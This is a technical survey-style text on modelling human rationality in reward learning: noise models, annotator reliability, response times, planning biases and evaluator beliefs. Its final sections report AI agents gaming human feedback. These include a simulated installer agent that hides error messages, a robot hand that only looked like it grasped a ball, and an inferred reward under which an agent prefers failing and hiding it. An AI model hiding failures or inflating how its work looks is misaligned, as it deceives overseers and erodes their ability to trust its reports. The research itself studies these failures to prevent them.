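McFadden's random-utility argument ties β to the spread of tastes that the analyst can't observe. If these tastes are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with scale σ, the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1/σ. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes human raters this way. The usual formula fixes σ at 1, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows. A low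 β can therefore come from strong tastes that the analyst can't observe, and an assistant that treated them as mistakes would override them.

Rawat and Rust mention another justification, from the economists Matějka and McKay (2015), who assume that learning about the options takes effort and that people choose as well as they can given what they learn. This leads to the same formula, but only for a single choice. In a longer task, the model would also have to track what the person learns along the way.

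### Other shapes of noise

Thurstone's model gives each option normally distributed noise. In the version that Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, compare with the Boltzmann model,

P(A over B) = Φ(β × (r(A) − r(B)) / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A simpler alternative is a constant error rate, with the person picking the worse option equally often however much the two differ. The table gives the chance of picking the worse option when all three models agree at a difference of 1.

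| Difference in reward | Boltzmann | Normal noise | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 47.5% | 26.9% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 3.2% | 26.9% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 0.10% | 26.9% |

The Boltzmann and normal models are nearly indistinguishable on hard choices, but on easy ones a mistake is about six times as surprising under the normal model as under the Boltzmann model. A constant error rate is implausible for hard choices, because errors should approach 50% as two options become equal, but it suits mistakes unrelated to difficulty, such as clicking the wrong button.

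A model called Crowd-BT combines the two ideas. The annotator forms a Bradley–Terry preference but reports it correctly only with probability q:

P(A over B) = q × σ(d) + (1 − q) × σ(−d)

Here d is r(A) − r(B) and σ(d) is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). With q = 0.9, a single answer can shift the odds between two reward functions by at most a factor of 9, while the plain Boltzmann model has no such limit. Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of answers are random, which similarly caps the shift at a factor of 19.

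Shejole and colleagues compared these models on two sets of real judgments with known correct answers. In one, 4,091 workers judged which of two faces was older, and in the other, 624 workers judged which of two passages was harder to read. The table shows how often the learned scores put a pair in the right order.

| Model | Faces | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all workers equally reliable | 79.0% | 68.0% |
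| Boltzmann, β for each worker | 79.2% | 69.6% |
| Normal noise, reliability for each worker | 79.2% | 69.3% |
| Crowd-BT, q for each worker | 79.2% | 70.0% |

The shape of the noise made little difference. Letting reliability vary between workers helped somewhat more, at least for the passages. The face dataset had less to correct because its creators had already removed workers who failed easy test questions.

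### β and the scale of the reward

The Boltzmann formula contains β only as a multiplier of the reward. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so no amount of evidence of one kind can separate β from the scale of the rewards. Shejole and colleagues therefore fix the scale by convention. After each round of estimation, they center the rewards on zero, rescale them to a standard size and adjust the workers' βs to match.

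This is often harmless, because doubling all rewards doesn't change which policy is best. In the canteen example, β mattered because both hypotheses fixed the difference in reward between cake and salad at 1. Any prior that assigns more probability to some reward sizes than others has a similar effect.

When an assistant combines several kinds of evidence, the ratios between their βs also matter. Suppose that after the ten lunches the assistant asks the person directly, and they say they would rather have salad. If β is 1 for both lunches and answers, the odds still favor cake, by 2.7 to 1. If β is 1 for lunches but 3 for answers, the odds favor salad by 2.7 to 1. The answer outweighs the lunches whenever its β is more than twice theirs. Doubling both βs makes the assistant more confident in its conclusion without changing it.

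### Fitting β for each kind of evidence

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested whether measuring these separate βs is worth the effort. Earlier work had usually either left β out, which sets it to 1, or used the same value for every kind of feedback.

Their main experiments used 10 × 10 grids with tiles of four colors, each color with its own reward. Simulated people gave demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. For demonstrations, the likelihood model was the causal-entropy formula with β added, and for comparisons it was Bradley–Terry. For a stop, the person saw the robot's planned trajectory and chose the moment t at which to end it:

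P(t) = exp(β × r(first t steps)) / Σ exp(β × r(first k steps))

The sum covers every possible stopping time k as a separate option, so the timing of the stop is informative, as well as the choice between switching off and doing nothing.

To fit β, the researchers gave each simulated person four known reward functions and collected five pieces of feedback for each function. The learner chose the β that made this feedback most probable, then used it to infer an unknown reward function from five new pieces of feedback. The researchers measured how much reward was lost by acting on the inferred reward function, on a scale where 0 is as good as knowing the true one and 1 is no better than acting at random.

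The fitted values were off by 0.05 to 0.06 on average. When people were very noisy, fitting β led to much smaller losses than assuming β = 1, and did about as well as knowing the true β. When people were more reliable than β = 1 implies, assuming β = 1 lost little reward but made the estimates of the reward numbers less accurate.

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Some gave too little weight to later rewards, some focused on the most intense moment of an experience, and others were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Fitting β to demonstrations reduced the losses from the first two biases. When a person had both, the average loss was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with the exact model of the biases, with standard errors of around 0.1. Fitting β didn't help with optimism. In the more extreme cases, no reward function combined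 with Boltzmann noise came close to matching the optimist's behavior.

In the user study, seven people each gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons for reward functions shown on the screen. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations difficult by running the game at six steps per second and letting the marker keep sliding if the player didn't press a key in time. They fitted β on four reward functions and tested it on the fifth, rotating through all five.

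| Evidence used | Fitted β against β = 1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Better | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No clear difference | 0.34 |
| Robot chooses which to request | Better | 0.0001 |

People made few mistakes in the comparisons, so there was little to gain from fitting β there. The benefit in the last row is large because β also affects which evidence the robot requests. In simulation, comparisons were the most informative for noisy people and demonstrations for reliable ones, even when β was the same for both types of feedback. A noisy demonstrator can produce any of a huge number of trajectories, most of which reveal little, whereas a well-chosen comparison offers only two options, both informative.

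Seven people is a small sample, and the method relies on telling them what to want. This is easy with colored tiles, but a developer can't readily ask someone to judge essays by another person's taste. Ghosal and colleagues say it is still an open question how to estimate β in practice.

### Why overestimating β does more harm

When β is high, the learner treats every mistake as strong evidence about what the person values, so setting β too high can lead it to all but rule out the true reward function. If someone picks an option whose true reward is d below the best, the true reward function gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−β × d). When d = 1, this limit is 37% at β = 1 and 0.7% at β = 5. By contrast, if they pick the best of n options, the true reward function gives that choice a probability of at least 1/n at any β. Setting β too low makes the candidate reward functions harder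 to tell apart and leaves the learner closer to its prior.

Ghosal and colleagues also state that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward function is always among the most likely ones, whatever β the learner assumes. This claim is too strong. If salad is really worth 1 more than cake, a reward function in which it is worth 2 more makes choosing salad more probable than the true one does, at any positive β.

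The canteen example shows how large the asymmetry is. Someone who values salad 1 more than cake, with a true β of 0.4, has about a 17% chance of taking cake on at least six days out of ten. When that happens, a learner that assumes β = 5 is at least 99.995% sure, wrongly, that the person prefers cake. In the opposite case, a highly reliable person takes salad on all ten days, and a learner that assumes β = 0.2 is 88% sure that the person prefers salad. The learner is less confident than it should be, but asking an extra question or observing a few more lunches would fix that.

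Ghosal and colleagues recommend underestimating β rather than overestimating it when its value is uncertain. This advice is less safe when there are several kinds of evidence. In one of their simulations, β was 10 for comparisons, 1 for stops and 0.1 for demonstrations. A robot that assumed 1 for all three underestimated how informative comparisons were, so it often asked for the wrong kind of evidence. It learned less than a robot that chose its questions using the correct values.

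### Noise that differs between people

A learner can estimate β for each annotator without knowing any correct answers. It alternates between estimating the rewards from everyone's answers, giving more weight to people with a higher β, and raising the β of people whose answers agree with those rewards. A β near 0 means someone is clicking at random, and a negative β means their answers are consistently reversed. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to the face data, making up as much as 44% of all workers, plain Bradley–Terry became much less accurate, while the models with a separate β for each worker were the most robust.

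Estimating more parameters requires more data. In simulations without reversed annotators, estimating β for each annotator worked best when answers were plentiful and did somewhat worse when they were scarce. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems understand emotion, estimates reliability separately for each annotator and each kind of emotional judgment. It uses a prior to keep these estimates reasonable when an annotator has given few answers, and cautions that the estimates aren't independent measures of accuracy.

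An annotator's β measures agreement with the inferred rewards, which come largely from the other annotators. Reversing every reward and every β leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the data alone can't show which annotators are reversed. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) resolve this by starting with all rewards at zero and trusting everyone equally, which lets the majority set the direction. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable annotators and one reversed one, this always recovered the right rewards, but it never did with one reliable annotator and three reversed ones. An annotator whose values differ from the majority's can get the same low or negative β as a spammer.

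An annotator's reliability can also depend on the subject. A nurse may be good at judging medical answers but bad at judging code. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) allows for this by letting β vary with the annotator and the context. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats an annotator's β as their level of commitment, which suggests that a developer might raise it through better incentives instead of only measuring it.

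### Difficulty and time

The Boltzmann model already predicts more errors when two options are close in reward, but people also make more errors when they hurry. Psychologists describe this with the *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence for each option until the balance reaches a threshold, a. The stronger the preference, the faster the evidence builds up. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use the following formulas, where d is again the difference in reward:

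P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2a × d))

average time = a × tanh(a × d) / d

The first is the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 2a, so β here measures caution. At a difference of 1, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of choosing correctly from 73% to 88%, but the decision takes 3.3 times as long. A rater working to a deadline would have a lower threshold and therefore a lower β.

Response times can also separate β from the strength of a preference, which choices alone can't do:

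| | Careful person, weak preference | Hasty person, strong preference |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold a | 1 | 0.5 |
| Difference in reward | 0.5 | 1 |
| Chance of picking the preferred option | 73% | 73% |
| Average time | 0.92 | 0.23 |

These two people make the same choices equally often, but the careful one takes four times as long. The learner can use this difference to tell them apart only if the evidence is equally noisy for both and the learner can subtract the time they spend reading.

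Response times are most useful for easy choices. At a = 1, people choose correctly 99.8% of the time when the difference is 3 and 99.995% of the time when it is 5, so a learner would need thousands of answers to tell these apart. The average response times, 0.33 and 0.20, differ clearly. Sawarni and colleagues prove that for linear rewards, the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but only polynomially if the learner also uses response times. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) finds that choices alone aren't always enough for a reward model to adapt to a new rater from a few examples, but choices with response times are, if people follow the drift-diffusion model.

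In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) make a weaker assumption. They assume only that faster answers reflect stronger preferences within groups of similar judgments, such as those by a single annotator. In simulations where annotators worked at different speeds, their method matched plain Bradley–Terry with 61 to 83% of the data. The response times were simulated, however, and for language models the researchers measured preference strength by agreement between annotators instead. With long chatbot answers, differences in reading time could easily hide differences in preference strength.

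## Modeling systematic mistakes in planning

A rater working to a deadline makes more mistakes. A lower β describes this well if the mistakes are random, but many human mistakes tend in one direction. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. People commonly underestimate how long work will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. A model with only random error can't distinguish a student who underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

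Errors in one direction don't cancel out. Suppose someone chooses each evening between watching another episode of a series, worth 1 right away, and going to bed early, worth 1.6 the next day. They give the next day only half weight, so the early night feels worth 0.8, and at β = 3 they watch the episode on 65% of evenings. A learner that has the correct β but assumes all errors are random will infer that the episode is worth 0.2 more than the early night, when it is actually worth 0.6 less. More data makes the learner more confident in this wrong answer, as with the broken espresso machine.

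Random error alone can't cause this reversal. In the Boltzmann model, a person with any positive β picks the better of two options more than half the time, so a long enough record of their choices favors that option. A bias can make the person usually pick the worse option. A learner that assumes a lower β would then be less sure, but would still favor the worse option.

### Biases in the planning equation

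A *planner* is the rule that turns a person's reward function into a policy. The standard planner solves the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state by the best action available there:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′))

The sum covers every possible next state s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. To solve the equation, a computer sets V = 0 for every state, then applies the equation repeatedly. Each pass includes rewards one step further into the future.

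Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, showed that changing one part of this equation at a time reproduces many of the biases that psychologists have described. Most rows of the table follow their formulas. The form of hyperbolic discounting comes from Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, and the treatment of false beliefs from Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*

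| Bias | What changes in the equation |
|---|---|
| Short sight (steep discounting) | A smaller γ |
| Short sight (limited horizon) | The calculation stops after h passes |
| Hyperbolic discounting | A reward d steps away has weight 1 / (1 + k × d) |
| False beliefs about how the world works | The person's own beliefs, T, replace P |
| Illusion of control | Pⁿ, rescaled to add up to 1, replaces P |
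| Optimism or pessimism | P × exp(ω × (r + γ × V)), rescaled, replaces P |
| Risk sensitivity and loss aversion | f(r) replaces r, where f(r) = ln(1 + r) for gains and −c × ln(1 − r) for losses |

With the illusion of control, n is above 1 and likely outcomes seem even more likely. If a step on ice goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time, a person with n = 2 acts as if it went in the intended direction 97% of the time. They may therefore walk along the edge of a hole, and a learner that assumes they know the odds will infer that they don't much mind falling in.

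An optimistic person overestimates the probability of good outcomes. A lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning 10 and a 99% chance of losing 1 is a bad buy, but a person with optimism ω = 0.3 acts as if the chance of winning were 21%. A learner that assumes the person knows the odds and bought the ticket deliberately would have to conclude that they value winning at more than 99.

Because f flattens out, someone offered either a sure gain of 4 or a coin toss for 10 or nothing takes the sure 4 (1.61 against 1.20), and someone facing the same amounts as losses prefers the coin toss. Losses weigh more than gains because of c. At c = 2, the person refuses a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 5. The formula applies f to every step separately, so losing 5 and then winning 10 feels like −1.19, while gaining 5 in a single step feels like +1.79. A designer who uses the formula therefore has to decide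 what the person experiences as a single gain or loss.

Under ordinary discounting, each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same fraction. Under hyperbolic discounting, a day's delay reduces the value far more when the reward is near than when it is distant. With k = 1 per day, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's money has half weight. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the two weights, 1/32 and 1/31, are almost equal. On day 30, they will prefer to take the $100 immediately.

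### Inferring a named bias together with the preferences

People who change their minds like this also differ in whether they see it coming. Evans and colleagues model both kinds. The value of an action at delay d is

EU(s, a, d) = r(s, a) / (1 + k × d) + the average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

where a′ is the action the person expects to take next. A *naive* planner predicts a′ with delay d + 1, as if their future self will weigh rewards the way they do today. A *sophisticated* planner predicts it with delay 0, which is how things will actually feel when the moment comes. Both then choose with Boltzmann noise.

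The test case is a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice takes the shortest route to the café but goes into a donut store on the way. This makes little sense as a plan for getting donuts, because the other branch was closer to where she started. Naive planning explains her behavior. Suppose k = 1, the donut store she enters is five steps from the start and the café is three steps beyond it. At the start, Alice prefers the café if it is worth more than 1.5 times as much to her as the donuts. At the donut store's door, she prefers the donuts unless the café is worth more than 4 times as much. Her route therefore suggests that she values the café between 1.5 and 4 times as much as the donuts she ate. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donut store.

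The learner computes a joint posterior over rewards, beliefs, type of planner, k and noise level. In one test, a character ate donuts twice and went to the café once, by Beth's route. The learner assigned a 59% probability to the character preferring the café. A model without temptation inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the café visit as noise.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. Of 50 people shown the same three trips, 54% thought the character preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. In another experiment, 71 people explained a single trip in their own words, without knowing what the character believed. Their explanations often involved the character having a false belief, for example that Beth was heading for the noodle shop and didn't know it was closed. The learner also ranked such explanations above temptation, because temptation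 explains the trip only under a narrow range of rewards.

This shows that the method's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but it doesn't show that they are correct. Both 59% and 54% are close to an even split, and the characters had no real preferences to check the inferences against. Evans and colleagues also call for a better standard than human guesses.

The method also requires someone to name the right bias in advance. Shah and colleagues point out that if a learner tried to explain the graduate student's behavior by hyperbolic discounting, it might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing for their own sake. An assistant acting on that inference could delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

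### Inferring what a person believes about the world

Someone can plan well and still act badly because they misunderstand how their actions work. Reddy and colleagues simulated a user moving through a 7 × 7 grid with scrambled buttons, so that pressing "left" might move them down. A learner that assumes the user knows what the buttons do would infer from that press that the user wanted to go down.

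The method replaces the real dynamics P with the user's beliefs T in the causal-entropy formula for demonstrations:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′))

The learner first watches the user attempt tasks with known goals and finds the T that makes their actions most probable. It then keeps T fixed and infers the reward on new tasks.

One known task isn't enough, because the learner could explain the user's actions by assuming the user believes every button leads to the target. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks. They also tried restricting the possible beliefs, so that the user could only believe a button does something that some real button does. The restriction helped when the buttons were scrambled the same way everywhere, but had mixed effects when the scrambling varied across the grid.

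In simulation, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the scrambled user's reward, while the two-stage method recovered it accurately. A method that inferred beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. Much of the two-stage method's accuracy therefore came from the known tasks.

Twelve people then played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often and played as if they underestimated gravity. The learner found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. An assistant then replaced each command with the action that would have the effect the player seemed to expect. With this help, players landed successfully far more often, and their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on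 a seven-point scale.

The assistant also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have helped players regardless of what they believed. Slow reactions could also be mistaken for a belief that the game runs more slowly. The study with real players tested assistance, so the evidence that this method infers rewards correctly comes only from simulation.

### Learning the planner from data

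Nobody has a full list of human biases, so a natural approach is to learn the planner along with the values. Shah and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a *value iteration network*, a neural network structured like repeated applications of the Bellman equation, with the details learned from data.

Such a learner needs further assumptions, because data alone can't separate a bias from a value. For example, someone who maximizes a reward function behaves exactly like someone who minimizes its negative. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and added one of two other assumptions. In one version, they gave the learner the person's rewards on 7,000 tasks and had it infer the rewards on 1,000 others. In the other, they gave it no rewards but assumed that the person was close to optimal. In that version, they first trained a network to imitate optimal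 planning, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together.

The researchers simulated twelve people on 14 × 14 grids: an optimal planner, five planners with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and a noisy version of each. The table shows how much of the maximum possible reward an AI earned by acting on what it inferred.

| Learner's planner | People without noise | People with noise |
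|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network started as optimal, then adjusted | 87% | 86% |
| Network trained from scratch, no known rewards | 3% | 3% |
| Exact calculation, assuming near-optimal planning | 96% | 48% |

Learning the planner was the safest choice among the networks because it did well with both groups. But Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a network is much larger than this benefit. For the optimal person, the exact calculation earned 98% of the possible reward, while the network trained on known rewards earned 87%.

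That conclusion holds for the people without noise. For those with noise, the exact calculation did far worse than the learned planners, falling to 9% for the person whose only flaw was Boltzmann noise. Assuming the wrong bias also did little harm in this task, because an AI could earn nearly full reward just by working out which square was best, and most of the biased people eventually reached that square. The wrong bias might have reduced the reward more in a task that depended on finer trade-offs.

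The network trained from scratch predicted people's actions best, yet its inferred rewards earned only about 3% of the maximum for every simulated person. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72% of the optimal person's actions, compared with 62% for the network trained on known rewards and 26% for the exact calculation, even though the exact calculation inferred the best rewards for that person. Several actions are often equally good, which lowers all these accuracies, but the ranking by accuracy is still almost the reverse of the ranking by reward. Without a fixed starting point, training could choose any code for passing information from the "reward" to the planner, and nothing made that code match what the person wanted.

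### When a bias reveals more than good planning

Because the network made errors, its results did not show how much a perfect model of a bias would help. Chan and colleagues measured this by giving the learner the exact formula for each simulated person's bias. They generated 20 random worlds, each with ten states and two actions, and calculated the learner's posterior over 64 possible reward functions after up to 30 observed steps.

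Every bias except the one based on f had some strength at which it revealed more about the reward than optimal behavior did, contrary to the initial expectation that optimal people would be the easiest to learn from. Strong optimism was the most informative. The likely reason is that an optimal person often does the same thing under many different reward functions, while a biased person's behavior varies more across them.

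A learner can infer more about a person's values from choices made with Boltzmann noise than from optimal choices. An optimal person always takes the better of two options, which shows only which one they prefer. If the learner knows the rationality parameter β exactly, it can also infer how much better that option is from how often a noisy person chooses the worse one.

The short-sighted walker is a clearer case. In a 5 × 5 grid of slippery ice, a large reward lies beyond a hole and a small one nearby. An optimal walker detours around the hole to the large reward whether the small one is worth 1 or 0, so we can't tell which from its route. A walker who looks only five steps ahead goes to the small reward if it is worth anything.

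A simplified version shows both the benefit and the danger. Suppose the far reward is worth 4, and the learner thinks the near one is equally likely to be worth 0, 1 or 4. It is actually worth 1. The short-sighted walker goes to the near reward whenever it is worth more than 0. The optimal walker goes to whichever reward is worth more, choosing at random if they are equal.

| Walker | Learner's assumption | Where the walker goes | Probability given to the truth |
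|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | Short-sighted | Near reward | 50% |
| Optimal | Optimal | Far reward | 40% |
| None observed | None | | 33% |
| Short-sighted | Boltzmann, β = 1 | Near reward | 8% |

The learner in the last row assumes that the walker saw both rewards and turned down the far one. It therefore assigns an 88% probability that the near reward is worth as much as the far one, which is less accurate than its estimate before watching the walker.

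In both their random worlds and a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational did much more harm than any difference between the biases, and sometimes left the learner worse off than its prior. In the driving simulation, a car had to merge between two others, and the learner had to infer which of four weights the driver gave to keeping up speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in the same way whatever the weight, so the learner could only guess. Drivers who planned three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so a learner with the correct model typically raised its probability for the true weight from 25% to about 50%.

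Some of the harm from the Boltzmann assumption probably comes from overconfidence, because Chan and colleagues set β to 10 in this comparison. In the simplified example, β = 10 gives the truth almost no probability, while β = 0.1 gives it 32%, close to the prior. A low β prevents the worst errors, as Ghosal and colleagues found for short-sighted people, but only because the AI learns almost nothing from the route.

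An approximate model of the bias often helped too. A learner given the type of bias but not its strength usually did better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise, and so did a learner that confused steep discounting with a limited horizon. Knowing roughly which mistake to expect may therefore help designers. However, the experiments used simulated people with one bias each, and real people have several at once. Chan and colleagues also suggest teaching people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, but the experiments did not test this.

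Explicit models of bias are still a specialized topic. Rawat and Rust say that both economics and inverse reinforcement learning infer preferences by assuming that people maximize expected reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a method designed for risk that Singh and colleagues published in 2018. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) uses altered Bellman equations to bound how far such errors can distort the inferred reward.

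### Large predictors of human choice

Researchers have since built much larger models of human behavior without specifying any biases. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduced the best known, Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz's group fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Such a model may seem the obvious replacement for the Boltzmann model if it predicts people better than any hand-written formula.

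Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested whether Centaur also behaves like a person when it acts alone. This needs a separate test because a poor model can predict well if it is given the person's previous choice. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines for 100 rounds and switches once, after the better machine changes. The rule "people repeat their last choice" predicts nearly every round correctly, but a simulated player following that rule would never switch.

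| Task | Predicting the next choice | Playing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Two machines whose odds swap halfway | Better than the language model it came from | Adapted weakly, and in some runs never switched |
| Two machines, with one or six free choices | About as good as a specialized model | Didn't explore more when more choices remained, as people do |
| Sorting cards by a hidden rule that changes | Worse than a specialized model | Made many more errors than people do |

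Centaur's training data included the first two kinds of task but not the card sorting. In the first task, Centaur had to predict the choices of a simple simulated learner, so that result is weaker evidence about real people than the other two.

Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behavior without proposing any mechanism of thought, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's outputs doesn't show that the process behind them is humanlike. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that Centaur behaves implausibly when researchers make simple changes to an experiment or give it absurd instructions. An engineer who only wants forecasts could accept the first two objections and still use the model. The third objection matters more, because an AI that acts on people's behalf will put them in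 new situations.

Centaur has a more basic problem for inferring values. It gives the probability of a choice based on the instructions and earlier choices, but a likelihood model has to give that probability for each possible reward function. A researcher could try to put the reward function in the instructions, because laboratory experiments often state what earns points. Centaur's predictions would then have to change correctly whenever the stated rewards changed, and its weak response when the odds swapped suggests they may not. Outside the laboratory, people act on their own values, which no instructions state.

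As with the ten canteen lunches, even predicting someone's choices perfectly wouldn't settle what they value. This problem can remain in new surroundings. Shah and colleagues' network trained from scratch predicted behavior best on new grids but recovered almost nothing of the reward.

If a large predictor beats a hand-written model by a wide margin, the hand-written model is missing some regular pattern, which may be a bias. Deciding whether the pattern is a bias or a preference requires other evidence, such as the tasks with known rewards used by Reddy et al. and Shah et al. These tasks help only if people make the same mistakes when pursuing their own goals.

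## Allowing for what the evaluator cannot see

The *Lunar Lander* players misjudged how the game worked, and people who evaluate an AI can also misjudge what it did. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells a case from 2017, in which people compared video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators approved because it looked like a grasp on video. A learner that assumes the evaluators saw correctly will reward putting the hand in front of the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) points out that a learner given the evaluators' beliefs would correctly infer that they value grasping.

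### Putting the evaluator's belief in the formula

Write o for what the evaluator sees of a run, such as a video or a log, and B(t | o) for the probability they then give to trajectory t. With G(t) for the return of that trajectory, the run looks to them as if it is worth

estimate(o) = Σ B(t | o) × G(t)

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, put this estimate into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the true return:

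P(o over o′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (estimate(o) − estimate(o′))))

In the general choice formula, this changes the grounding. A run now stands for what the evaluator thinks happened.

Suppose an AI agent installs software and the evaluator reads only the log. In run A, the installation fails and the agent hides the error message. This outcome is worth −2, while a successful installation would be worth 2. When the log is clean, the evaluator assigns a 75% probability to success and 25% to a hidden failure, so run A looks worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1. Run B is a modest job worth 0.5, and the evaluator sees all of it.

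| | Run A | Run B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it looks | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| What it is worth | −2 | 0.5 | −2.5 |

At β = 1, the evaluator picks run A 62% of the time. A learner that assumes the evaluator saw everything infers that A is better by 0.5, but A is actually worse by 2.5. As with planning biases, neither more comparisons nor a lower β corrects the ranking. An agent trained on the inferred reward will hide its errors.

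Evaluators also miss things they could see. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that if people give more attention to some comparisons than to others, a Bradley–Terry fit can reverse their true ranking of the options. Choices alone can't distinguish a weak preference from a lack of attention. When attention is low, the information in each answer grows with the square of attention, so halving attention quarters the information.

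### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues ask what an agent learns if a developer trains it on such feedback with the usual formula. They assume that a given trajectory always produces the same observation. With unlimited comparisons, the agent then learns how good each trajectory looks to the evaluator, up to a constant, and training favors the policy that looks best on average.

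The *overestimation error* of a trajectory is how much better it looks than it is, or zero if it looks no better. The *underestimation error* is how much worse it looks than it is, or zero if it looks no worse. Run A has an overestimation error of 3. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference, and it looks better.
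- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference, and it is actually worse.

Overjustification is like a PhD student spending a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did. The supervisor ends up better informed, but the meeting is less useful because it leaves no time to plan the next steps.

The main theorem compares the truly best policy with a policy that looks best but is worth less. Relative to the truly best policy, the best-looking one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. This gap is larger for the best-looking policy because it looks better and is worth less. So either its overestimation is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimation is lower, which is overjustification. The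 definitions don't require the agent to intend to deceive anyone.

Two simulated examples show how each failure arises. In one, the agent can suppress error messages while installing a package. If the log doesn't mention the package, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If the evaluator thinks hiding is unlikely, the agent learns to hide failures. In the other, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on a long, detailed log that the evaluator dislikes. If the evaluator suspects that silence means the agent skipped the installation, the agent learns to turn on the long log anyway.

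Lang and colleagues also show that an evaluator who knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly would make estimates that are right on average, even if they saw nothing. But the policy changes during training, so an evaluator who thinks that a quarter of clean logs hide a failure may be right at the start and far too trusting later.

### What remains ambiguous

Even a learner that knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly may not be able to work out what they value. Write S for the worth of a successful installation and H for the worth of a hidden failure, and suppose the learner already knows that run B is worth 0.5. The choices between A and B then reveal only that

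0.75 × S + 0.25 × H = 1

The true values, S = 2 and H = −2, fit this equation, but so do S = 0 and H = 4. An agent trained on the second pair would prefer to fail and hide it.

Lang and colleagues prove that, in general, the choices determine the returns up to a constant and any change that some reward function could produce and that averages to zero under every belief the evaluator forms. They call the set of such changes the *ambiguity*. Here, lowering S by 1 and raising H by 3 is such a change.

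A second kind of log can remove the ambiguity. Suppose an unusually short log leaves the evaluator thinking success is 50% likely, and their choices show that they value what they see at 0. Then 0.5 × S + 0.5 × H = 0, and the only solution that also satisfies the earlier equation is S = 2 and H = −2.

Small errors in the assumed beliefs then cause only small errors in the inferred returns, as Lang and colleagues also prove. If the learner wrongly assumes 80% instead of 75% for the ordinary clean log, it infers that H is −1.67. The same mistake matters more when the evaluator's beliefs after the two logs are closer together. If the short log had left the evaluator at 70% instead of 50%, the learner would infer that H is −0.6.

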